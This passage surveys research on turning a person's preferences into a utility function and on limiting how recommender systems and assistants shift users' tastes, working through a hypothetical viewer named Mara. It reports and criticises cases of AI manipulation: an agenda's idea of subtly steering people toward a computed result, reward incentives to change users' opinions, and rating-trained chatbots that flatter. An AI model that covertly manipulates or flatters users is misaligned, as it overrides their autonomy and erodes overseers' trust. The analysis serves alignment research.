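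If Mara's wish worked this way, a weight of 1 would make video and reading equal at 5 each, and a higher weight would favor reading. The choice of arithmetic matters even more for weak preferences, because subtraction can erase a weak liking, while multiplying it by a positive number can't.

In Armstrong's scheme, however, disapproving of a preference can cancel it but can't reverse it. He distinguishes wanting to be fat from not wanting to care about one's body weight. Someone who doesn't want to care about her body weight wants her preference for being thin to disappear, not to be replaced by its opposite. Similarly, if Mara disapproves of her taste for videos, the service can give that taste zero weight, but her disapproval doesn't mean it should keep videos from her.

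The rate at which Mara would trade one thing for the other could justify a pair of multipliers. The AI could estimate how many evenings of video she would give up to become someone who reads. This gives both wishes a common unit, and according to the agenda, a person's own exchange rate should ultimately decide. But she might name a high number on Sunday morning and a low one on Tuesday, when she is tired, and then someone has to decide which answer counts.

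Her other choices might help determine how much weight to give her ideals. If she consistently gives her ideals about food twice the weight of her cravings and remains content with this, the same ratio may suit her evenings. This assumes that she treats ideals about food and ideals about reading the same way. She might also have a general view about how much her ideals should count. Philosophers, for example, might want their second-order preferences to count for more. But that view also needs a weight, and choosing it raises the same problem one level up.

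The remaining option is for the designers to choose the multipliers. In an online discussion, a critic worried that many people have terrible second-order preferences. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. This seems sensible for someone with cruel ideals, but it means the multipliers depend partly on what the designers think of a person's ideals.

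Armstrong hopes that such choices won't matter much, because any reasonable version of the procedure should avoid disasters. For example, a person's strong preference against killing would outweigh a combination of minor preferences that favored it. This is plausible when the weights are very unequal, such as 100 against 1, because no moderate multiplier would reverse them. But the argument doesn't apply to weights of 6 and 4, which a moderate multiplier could reverse, and second-order preferences are most likely to change the outcome in close cases like this.

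People may also have preferences about the procedure, which the agenda treats separately. For example, Mara might want anything she desires only after ten at night to count for less. Under the agenda, such a wish would affect how the AI combines her preferences, but a direct demand about the result, such as that the final utility function be simple, would not. In the toy model, the robot wants preferences it holds less consistently to count for less. The effect of this wish depends on its weight and on the weight the designers gave to the standard method.

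### Preferences that refer to themselves

To avoid loops, the agenda orders second-order preferences so that each can affect only those below it. Some preferences don't fit any order because they apply to themselves. The wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight, while the wish for complex values is also simple and could undermine itself.

*Resolving human values completely and adequately* handles loops by ignoring what a preference implies about itself and averaging the results of applying the preferences in every possible order. Suppose Mara's wish to trust her cravings has a weight of 6, her wish to overrule them has a weight of 4, and each opposes the other at full strength. Whichever wish the AI applies first then subtracts its whole weight from the other. If the AI starts with the wish to trust them, that wish stays at 6 and the other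 falls to 0, since weights can't be negative. If it starts with the wish to overrule them, that wish stays at 4 and the other falls to 2. On average, trusting her cravings gets 4 and overruling them gets 2.

A commenter on *Resolving human values completely and adequately* suggests making all the adjustments at once and repeating them until the weights settle. In this example, they settle at 6 and 0, so two reasonable methods give different answers about whether Mara's wish to overrule her cravings counts at all. The commenter acknowledges that the weights can also alternate without settling. If both wishes started at 5, for example, both would fall to 0, return to 5 and fall again. Armstrong says that his mathematics here contains no real insight, and its main advantage is that it always gives an answer.

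### Openness to argument and the wish to grow

Many people want to change their values when they hear a good argument. If the procedure accepted this conditional wish without limits, an AI could prepare a long and persuasive case for almost anything, count the person as wanting to agree with it, and get around the rule that questions must be short. The agenda therefore counts a conditional wish only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, would satisfy its condition. It also gives more weight to conditional wishes that fit a consistent picture of who the person is or wants to be. Armstrong adds that a wish to believe any convincing theory might cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing.

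The limit on length is an imperfect way to exclude manipulation. It allows a misleading five-word slogan but excludes a year of study, which may be the kind of influence a person hoped for. If Mara wants to change through slow reading and long conversations, that wish is hard to accommodate, because the procedure includes only the effects that short experiences would have on her.

The wish to keep growing is a broader problem, because the synthesis describes a person's preferences at roughly one time. Armstrong thinks people's preferences will probably become fixed once people can control their own minds better. He would rather start with an adequate set than let preferences drift until they happen to settle. He also recognizes that many people regard moral growth as part of who they are.

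Some growth is compatible with a fixed utility function. A person who wants whatever political system helps people flourish can change her politics as she learns more, without changing that aim. Designers could also make someone's values become steadily less selfish, but Armstrong thinks this would be a cheat, because her final values would be known from the start. Real openness would mean letting her values change within certain areas and accepting that an AI serving them would be less efficient. He leaves the details for later work.

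*Resolving human values completely and adequately* adds that an AI could let a person grow, but would have trouble if she also wanted it to follow the values she ended up with. If the service built Mara's utility function in January and she came to love poetry by June, it would have to either keep following the January function or build a new one, and it could influence in advance what the new one would be.

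### When the person rejects the result

Suppose the service told Mara that, properly combined, her preferences favored a little reading and a lot of television. She might reject this just because a machine had said it. Armstrong calls this reaction "You're not the boss of me!" If she would object equally to every result, the AI could ignore the objection, because no other result would reduce it. If she would object less to some results, the AI could take that into account. Armstrong also suggests involving people in the construction, which might make them more willing to accept the outcome.

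More troublingly, the agenda also suggests that if the designers were confident that the result was fairly safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences toward it. When a commenter asked why, Armstrong answered that people have inconsistent preferences and tend to reject a machine's account of what they really want, insisting on a slightly different one. The commenter proposed letting people change the result whenever they liked, since they might learn from experience that constant changes did not serve them well. The commenter also argued that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and might rebel more.

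The manipulation would also conflict with the procedure's aims, because most people dislike covert manipulation and a faithful synthesis should include that dislike. Manipulating Mara would then count against the AI under the utility function it was trying to protect. The agenda uses the same reasoning elsewhere, where it relies on people's other preferences to stop an AI from forcibly rewriting them.

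An AI might have a reason to manipulate people even if nobody recommended it. Armstrong imagines an AI that expects a person's preference to end up with a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The AI uses the average, 5, so the person will disagree with it either way. If the person also wants to agree with the AI's account of their values, the AI can satisfy that wish by changing the person so that the weight moves toward 5. Armstrong notes that the person might find this dubious.

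### Whether there is anything to check the result against

One commenter on the agenda pointed out that once the designers have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, the AI has no "actual preferences" left to compare its answer with. Armstrong agreed and said this was one reason he wrote about constructing a utility function rather than learning one.

To illustrate how preferences are constructed, he ranked ten Star Wars films. The ranking did not exist until he made it, and he thought he would have produced a different one in another mood. But he was sure that *The Empire Strikes Back* was excellent and *The Phantom Menace* was terrible. He had also hoped to place *Revenge of the Sith* higher, yet he ranked it below every film that wasn't a prequel. Afterward, he could not tell whether this hope was a second-order preference about his ranking or an ordinary preference for the film,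 which is a problem for a procedure that treats the two differently.

His ranking suggests a partial check. Designers could run several reasonable versions of the procedure and rely only on the conclusions they share. Mara would prefer an evening at home to a mugging under every version, but her choice between video and reading would depend on the version. An assistant could treat that second conflict as unresolved and let her decide. Even a shared conclusion could be wrong, because all the versions rest on the assumption that mental comparisons show what a person values.

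Another commenter doubted that machine learning could extend partial preferences to every possible situation. The commenter valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and thought that extending this preference would require solving a hard philosophical problem. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belonged to the earlier step of working out what a person's concepts refer to, which leaves the problem just as hard, and he agreed that current machine learning was not ready for that step.

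Armstrong later worked on this problem more directly. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast episode, discusses how an AI could extend concepts sensibly when circumstances change. Examples include extending the concept of mass after the discovery of special relativity, and that of a hot dog when someone invents a new combination of sausage and bread. The concept of manipulation may need to be extended in the same way. Mara knows what she thinks of pushy salespeople, but may never have considered an assistant that tells her only true things, in an order chosen to change her mind. Whether her objection covers that assistant depends on what she objects to in the salespeople.

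*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* criticizes the agenda for relying on too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, large models with few such parts eventually did better than carefully designed systems. The post also argues that people give unreliable advice about how an AI should combine their preferences, and that following some of it would be disastrous. One commenter responded that an AI could ask a person about cases where its possible interpretations of them disagreed. The critic replied that people also give poor answers about unfamiliar cases. Asking would therefore work best for everyday conflicts like Mara's, provided the questions did not change her view.

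Other critics question whether the result should be a utility function. One commenter wanted to build a robot that lets people correct it. A test for this property would score how the robot makes decisions, while a utility function scores states of the world. Translating one into the other takes several steps, and each could introduce errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them all.

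Armstrong argues in defense that utility functions are stable and easy to transfer between situations. In his view, agents with other kinds of preferences lose value needlessly, which pushes them toward a utility function anyway. This is a reason to give an AI a utility function, but it doesn't show that Mara's preferences already fit one. If she doesn't rank two ways of being influenced, the procedure will still give each a number, just as it gave a value to eggs on the conveyor belt.

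### Eliciting values as reasons

The weights in Armstrong's procedure record how strongly Mara wants to be a reader, but not why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that without the reasons, it is hard to distinguish a considered change of values from one caused by pressure or addiction. It also criticizes attempts to correct ordinary preferences with second-order ones, because they need outside judgments about, for example, what counts as full information. Even choosing which comparisons to ask about requires some theory of what values are, since the possible comparisons are endless.

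Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values support or improve on one another. Their main example comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), which defines a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well. When someone picks a restaurant for a meal with an old friend, whether it is quiet enough for a close conversation may express something she values, while whether it is open matters only as a means to the meal.

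Klingefjord and colleagues also define what makes one value wiser than another. A person considers a new value wiser in some context if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the old one. The new value may capture what really mattered about the old one, or balance it against something else. For example, an interview might show that Mara likes videos because they let her stop thinking about work, and books because they give her something to talk about afterward. She might then decide that she wants to rest in the evening without feeling afterward that she wasted it. A funny novel or a good documentary could satisfy that wish, so nobody would have to choose between multipliers of 1.1 and 1.5.

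Klingefjord and colleagues tested their method on 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when answering. If they began with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made or people they admired. It summarized the result on a card, which they could edit, and 97 percent of participants finished a card.

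Participants then read stories about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. If a majority agreed they had, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

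These results are encouraging for a process that took a median of 15 minutes, but they are weak evidence about what people would endorse on their own. GPT-4 wrote the stories with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A reader who agreed may have been responding to the storytelling, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. Showing other participants equally persuasive stories in which people moved the opposite way would help measure this effect.

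The method also relies on normative assumptions. It excludes reasons that are merely instrumental and treats some slogans as a cover for deeper values. Edelman and colleagues defend taking a position on the form of values while leaving their content to each person. But someone still has to decide whether Mara's wish to stop thinking about work is a value or only a means to being rested. The moral graph also combines many people's judgments, so a link in it shows what most participants considered wiser, and Mara might disagree.

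The main advantage of reasons for judging influence is that they let us examine a change as well as its result. If Mara came to prefer documentaries because she noticed something her earlier view had left out, she could explain the improvement, but she might have no such explanation if the service caught her when she was tired. She could also invent one, as people did when experimenters handed them the wrong photograph. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between real moral help and subtle manipulation among their open questions.

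Researchers have implemented only parts of either approach. Armstrong's robot shows how to combine weights and adjust them with second-order preferences, but he assigned the weights himself and assumed that machine learning had already grouped similar comparisons. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* explains that he had to revise his definition of a partial preference because the original couldn't express the idea that the world is better the more people smile. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he calls identifying people's mental models the most important part of the project, but the toy model doesn't include it.

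Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed people and built a moral graph from their answers. They also used its values to guide a GPT-4 chatbot in a demonstration, but left training a model on the graph to future work. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

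## Limits on influence that do not rely on inferred endorsement

Designers might not need to know which influences Mara accepts if they could limit how the service influences anyone. Researchers have proposed several such limits, at first mainly for recommender systems. Most compare what a system does with a baseline that someone has to choose, such as the tastes a user started with or the ones she would have developed without the system.

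### Penalties for leaving a natural course

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalize a recommender for moving people's preferences away from how they would naturally develop. A rule against all change would be too strict, because people's tastes change anyway. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, then use it to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender before anyone deploys it.

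"Natural" preference change is hard to define. The researchers' ideal is the course a person's preferences would take if she could see and absorb all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can do that, so they use the preferences she would develop under a recommender that picks items at random. During training, the new recommender is rewarded for how well its choices would engage the user under her current preferences, her initial preferences, and those she would have developed under random recommendations. It therefore gains little from shifting her preferences toward something that only her current self enjoys.

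Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so easier to engage, if they came to hold certain preferences. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement shifted users toward those preferences. The table gives each recommender's average engagement, as judged by each version of the user.

| Engagement judged by | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
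| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement, as measured by current preferences, by about 30 percent. Results were similar when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of the users instead of on the simulated users themselves, which matters because a real company would have only the model. But the researchers had trained the recommender to achieve the improvement in the lower two rows. The experiment shows that designers could enforce this standard with a moderate loss of engagement if real users behave like the simulated ones, but not that people would accept the changes the standard allows.

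Without the service, Mara might have read in the evenings, which is different from watching random videos. A random choice also depends on the catalog. If nine in ten videos are short clips, the "natural" course may lead her toward short clips. And if she asked the service to help her come to like documentaries, the method could penalize the service for succeeding. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes, because they list only a few changes they trust and treat the rest as suspect.

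### Removing the reward for changing people

A recommender rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change people's opinions if those opinions affect what they click. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal diagrams to find such incentives. They propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing the user's opinions does not increase its reward.

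Ashton and Franklin describe this remedy as serving the preferences a person would have had if she had never used the system. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes it as freezing a model of her preferences. These would lead to different recommendations over time. Suppose Mara would have taken up gardening in June with or without the service. A model frozen in January would leave out gardening. A model of her life without the service would include it, but someone would have to predict that life. Neither model would include a love of opera that she got from a film on the service, even if she is delighted to have it.

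The incentive can also return in another way. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a 2020 paper that uses the same example, warns that the predicted clicks must not include the effect of changed opinions. It adds that removing the incentive to control one thing achieves little if something else can stand in for it. For example, the service might be rewarded for how often Mara opens the app at midnight, though not for changing her tastes. If people who like short videos open the app at midnight most often, the service still has a reason to develop that taste in her. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that whether the remedy is safe depends on how designers obtained the model of the user. On one plausible reading, the recommender would still adapt its choices to how its posts influence people.

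Farquhar and colleagues generalize the approach. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it deliberately, as with a person's political beliefs. Their system scores an action only by effects that don't pass through the delicate part. It does this by calculating the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action.

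Suppose a short clip would bring two clicks from Mara tonight and five more over the next month, because it strengthens her taste for clips. A documentary would bring three clicks tonight and none later. An ordinary recommender compares seven clicks with three and shows the clip. If Mara's tastes count as delicate, the service leaves out the five clicks that come from changing them, compares two with three, and shows the documentary. But if the clip would bring four clicks tonight instead of two, the service shows the clip, and her taste for clips grows as much as it would with the ordinary recommender.

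In the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, users became more interested in any topic they saw. The new objective slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept returning to the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may meet this condition, since such beliefs already withstand pressure from many directions, but they say this is hard to prove.

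The method also requires a model that can separate the two kinds of effect. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't do this, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If they count Mara's interest in reading as delicate, a service she has hired to make her a reader isn't rewarded for the evenings she reads because she has come to enjoy it, so it could help her in that way only by accident.

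### Eight ways to score a changing person

These proposals differ in which version of a person they use to judge a system's actions. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives by working out what a system would do under each in small examples. Their table covers Bob, whom a feed could turn into a conspiracy theorist; Diana, who starts out tired and whose trainer could nudge her to exercise; and Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

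| How the system judges its actions | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| By the person's values at each step | Changes them | Leaves him alone |
| By the person's values at the end | Changes them | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| By the person's initial values | Leaves them alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| By the values the person would have had without the system | Leaves them alone | Pushes him into poetry |
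| By the person's values at each step, with no departure from their natural course | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone |
| By the person's present values, ignoring the future | Leaves them alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| By one set of values the designers favor | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| By every set of values the person could come to have, each compared with inaction | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone |

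Bob and Diana have identical numbers and so share a column, which means any general rule that protects Bob from the feed also keeps Diana inactive. Designers could favor Bob's original values and Diana's later ones, but they would be deciding for themselves which influence was acceptable. Derek's case shows that a natural baseline doesn't prevent influence either. He would keep his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant would still serve it.

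Making a system ignore the future stops it from planning to change people, but it can still influence them when the reward is immediate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gains a click now and loses the user's trust later. A system that looked further ahead would avoid it. They also argue that the standard training of chatbots on people's ratings resembles judging by final values, since people rate a reply after reading it. This rewards a chatbot for winning them over, which may help explain why chatbots flatter.

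The last row of the table is their own proposal, and it comes closest to avoiding a choice between a person's earlier and later values. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could come to have. Suppose a month without the service is worth 5 to Mara by her January values and 4 by her December values. If a month of documentaries is worth 6 and 7, the service may show them. If a month of short clips is worth 3 and 9, the service may not show them, because they are worse than no service by her January values.

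This gives every possible version of Mara a veto, including versions that only the service could create. If the service could make her hate documentaries, it would have to stop showing them, even if it never changed her in that way. In Bob's and Diana's cases, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a result might be a reason to reconsider building the system. That seems right for Bob's feed, but the same reasoning would also rule out a trainer that Diana comes to value.

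Someone also has to decide what counts as inaction for a recommender, since it always has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because they expect a site that ranks posts by votes to do so by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If the default had been clickbait, different policies could have passed.

### Asking before the change

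Ashton and Franklin object that the natural-course penalty, the counterfactual preferences and the path-specific objective all ignore what the user thinks of the change. "Causal analysis alone won't cut it," they write. A service could influence two users through the same causal path, and one might welcome the result while the other resented it. A causal diagram would not distinguish the two cases unless it included the users' second-order preferences.

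The objection is sound, but it doesn't make the other methods useless. Their designers mostly hoped to reduce influence that raises the system's own score, and much of that influence may be unwelcome. A service that stopped profiting from changes in taste might do less harm even if it didn't know which users objected, though it would also give less help to users who wanted to change.

Ashton and Franklin's remedy is to ask for consent before a recommendation changes someone. This still requires identifying a second-order preference, since the question is whether the person wants to be changed. But asking about a single change is easier than working out Mara's general view from how she spends her evenings.

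The service first has to predict the change. Carroll and colleagues built a model in 2022 that could do this for simulated users, but they expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, partly through people's beliefs about the world. Learning these patterns may require much more data. Even with a good forecast, Mara might learn only that seven in ten users like her come to prefer shorter videos, and she would have to decide without knowing whether she was one of them.

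How much change each question covers also matters. If Mara watches 30 videos a night, asking about each one would mean nearly 11,000 questions a year, most of them about changes too small to notice. She could agree to every change and still object to their combined effect. Asking once in January about the whole year would avoid this, but the service would then have to forecast a year of changes.

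The service also has to explain its forecast to the user without steering her answer. *Constructive Alignment* points out that asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences, so there may be no neutral wording. The danger is greatest if the service profits when she says yes and can learn which wording gets the most agreement. Designers could reduce this danger by having someone outside the company write the question and by rewarding the service for accurate forecasts instead of for consent. They could also ask her the question in several wordings and treat inconsistent answers as a refusal. This would protect people without a settled view, but it would sometimes block a change they would have liked.

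A less demanding suggestion from Ashton and Franklin is to show people what the system has inferred about them. A service might show someone that it has inferred she likes 1970s musicals, list the films behind that inference, and let her say whether it is right. She can answer without forecasting anything. But if the service helped create that taste, she is judging the change after it has happened.

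Consent works best for people who want to change. Someone who wants to become a reader, as Mara does, can accept help with it. Problems arise when a person later changes her mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. She consented in advance to this refusal but now withdraws her consent, and asking her again would only show what she wants that night.

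### Norms for the assistant's role

People already have rules for some situations like this. A friend who had promised to keep someone off fast food might remind her of the promise once and then give way, while a doctor running a supervised diet might not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy a user's preferences. A general-purpose assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant, and a system with a narrower job would follow the standards for that job. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. One reason for the proposal is that preferences change and vary with context, so it is unclear what following them would mean for a system with a broad role.

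Norms based on roles can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which none of the general scoring rules could. Diana's trainer is supposed to encourage her when she doesn't feel like exercising, but Bob's news feed isn't supposed to convert him to conspiracy theories. A norm might also require the trainer to stop at some point, for example after Diana has refused twice.

A norm might forbid Mara's service from choosing the moments when she is tired. The service could follow it without knowing whether she would mind. But the people who agreed on the norm would have had to judge that most users would mind, or that nobody should do this to users even if they wouldn't. The judgment about acceptable influence would then rest on an agreement among many people, who can at least state their reasons and argue about them, rather than on one user's second-order preference.

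That agreement may be hard to reach. Companies, parents and heavy users would probably want different rules for a video service, and the result would depend on who took part and what happened if they failed to agree. AI systems might also have influenced the participants' views about what such systems should be allowed to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor methods based on agreement over adding up everyone's preferences, partly because people's values conflict.

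A norm made for most people can also fail someone with unusual wishes. Mara might want the service to reach her when she is tired, because that is the only time she is willing to try something new. The norm could allow exceptions for users who ask for them, but the service would then need a reliable way to tell whether she had really asked, which raises the same problems with consent. Without exceptions, the norm would deny her something she might want after careful thought.

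### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment*, which Kanwal and Tran presented at a workshop in January 2026, proposes five constraints on a system that pursues a person's well-being as best it can estimate it. The system should not set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments, move her preferences too far or too fast, or add to the factual errors that shape them. She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

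The paper calls these constraints "meta-preferences", although designers impose them and don't infer them from the person. The limit on influence compares her expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between the two at time *t*, the system must satisfy

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every time *t*,

where *B* is a total budget for influence and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time. The paper presents δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits distance from the baseline. If δ is 2, the service may move Mara by 2 in a single night.

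A lasting change also keeps using up the total budget, even if the person welcomes it. Suppose Mara's liking for books would stay at 4 out of 10 without the service, and the service raises it to 6, which delights her. The gap is 2 every month, so a budget of 20 runs out after ten months. From then on, the service can stay within the budget only by returning her liking to 4. A move from 4 to 2 would use up the budget at the same rate, because the gap measures the size of the change, not whether she welcomes it.

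The other constraints make up for some of this, but they have gaps too. The person judges the course of events by her final preferences, so an influence that changed them thoroughly enough could secure her endorsement. The constraint on factual errors would not stop a service from telling voters only true things in an order that favored one candidate. *Constructive Alignment* offers its constraints as one possible set and leaves open their exact form, the tolerances and the baseline. It is a mathematical sketch without an experiment, so nobody yet knows how the constraints would work together.

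The paper recognizes that no single baseline suits every case. Minimal intervention may be right for some systems, but it might be fairer to compare an educational system with a human tutor, who also changes what students care about. The paper adds that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. If Mara wants to become a reader, designers could therefore compare the service with a good tutor, and the change from 4 to 6 might not count against it. If she only wants something to watch, they should compare it with leaving her alone. To choose between these baselines, they would have to know whether she wants the service to change her.
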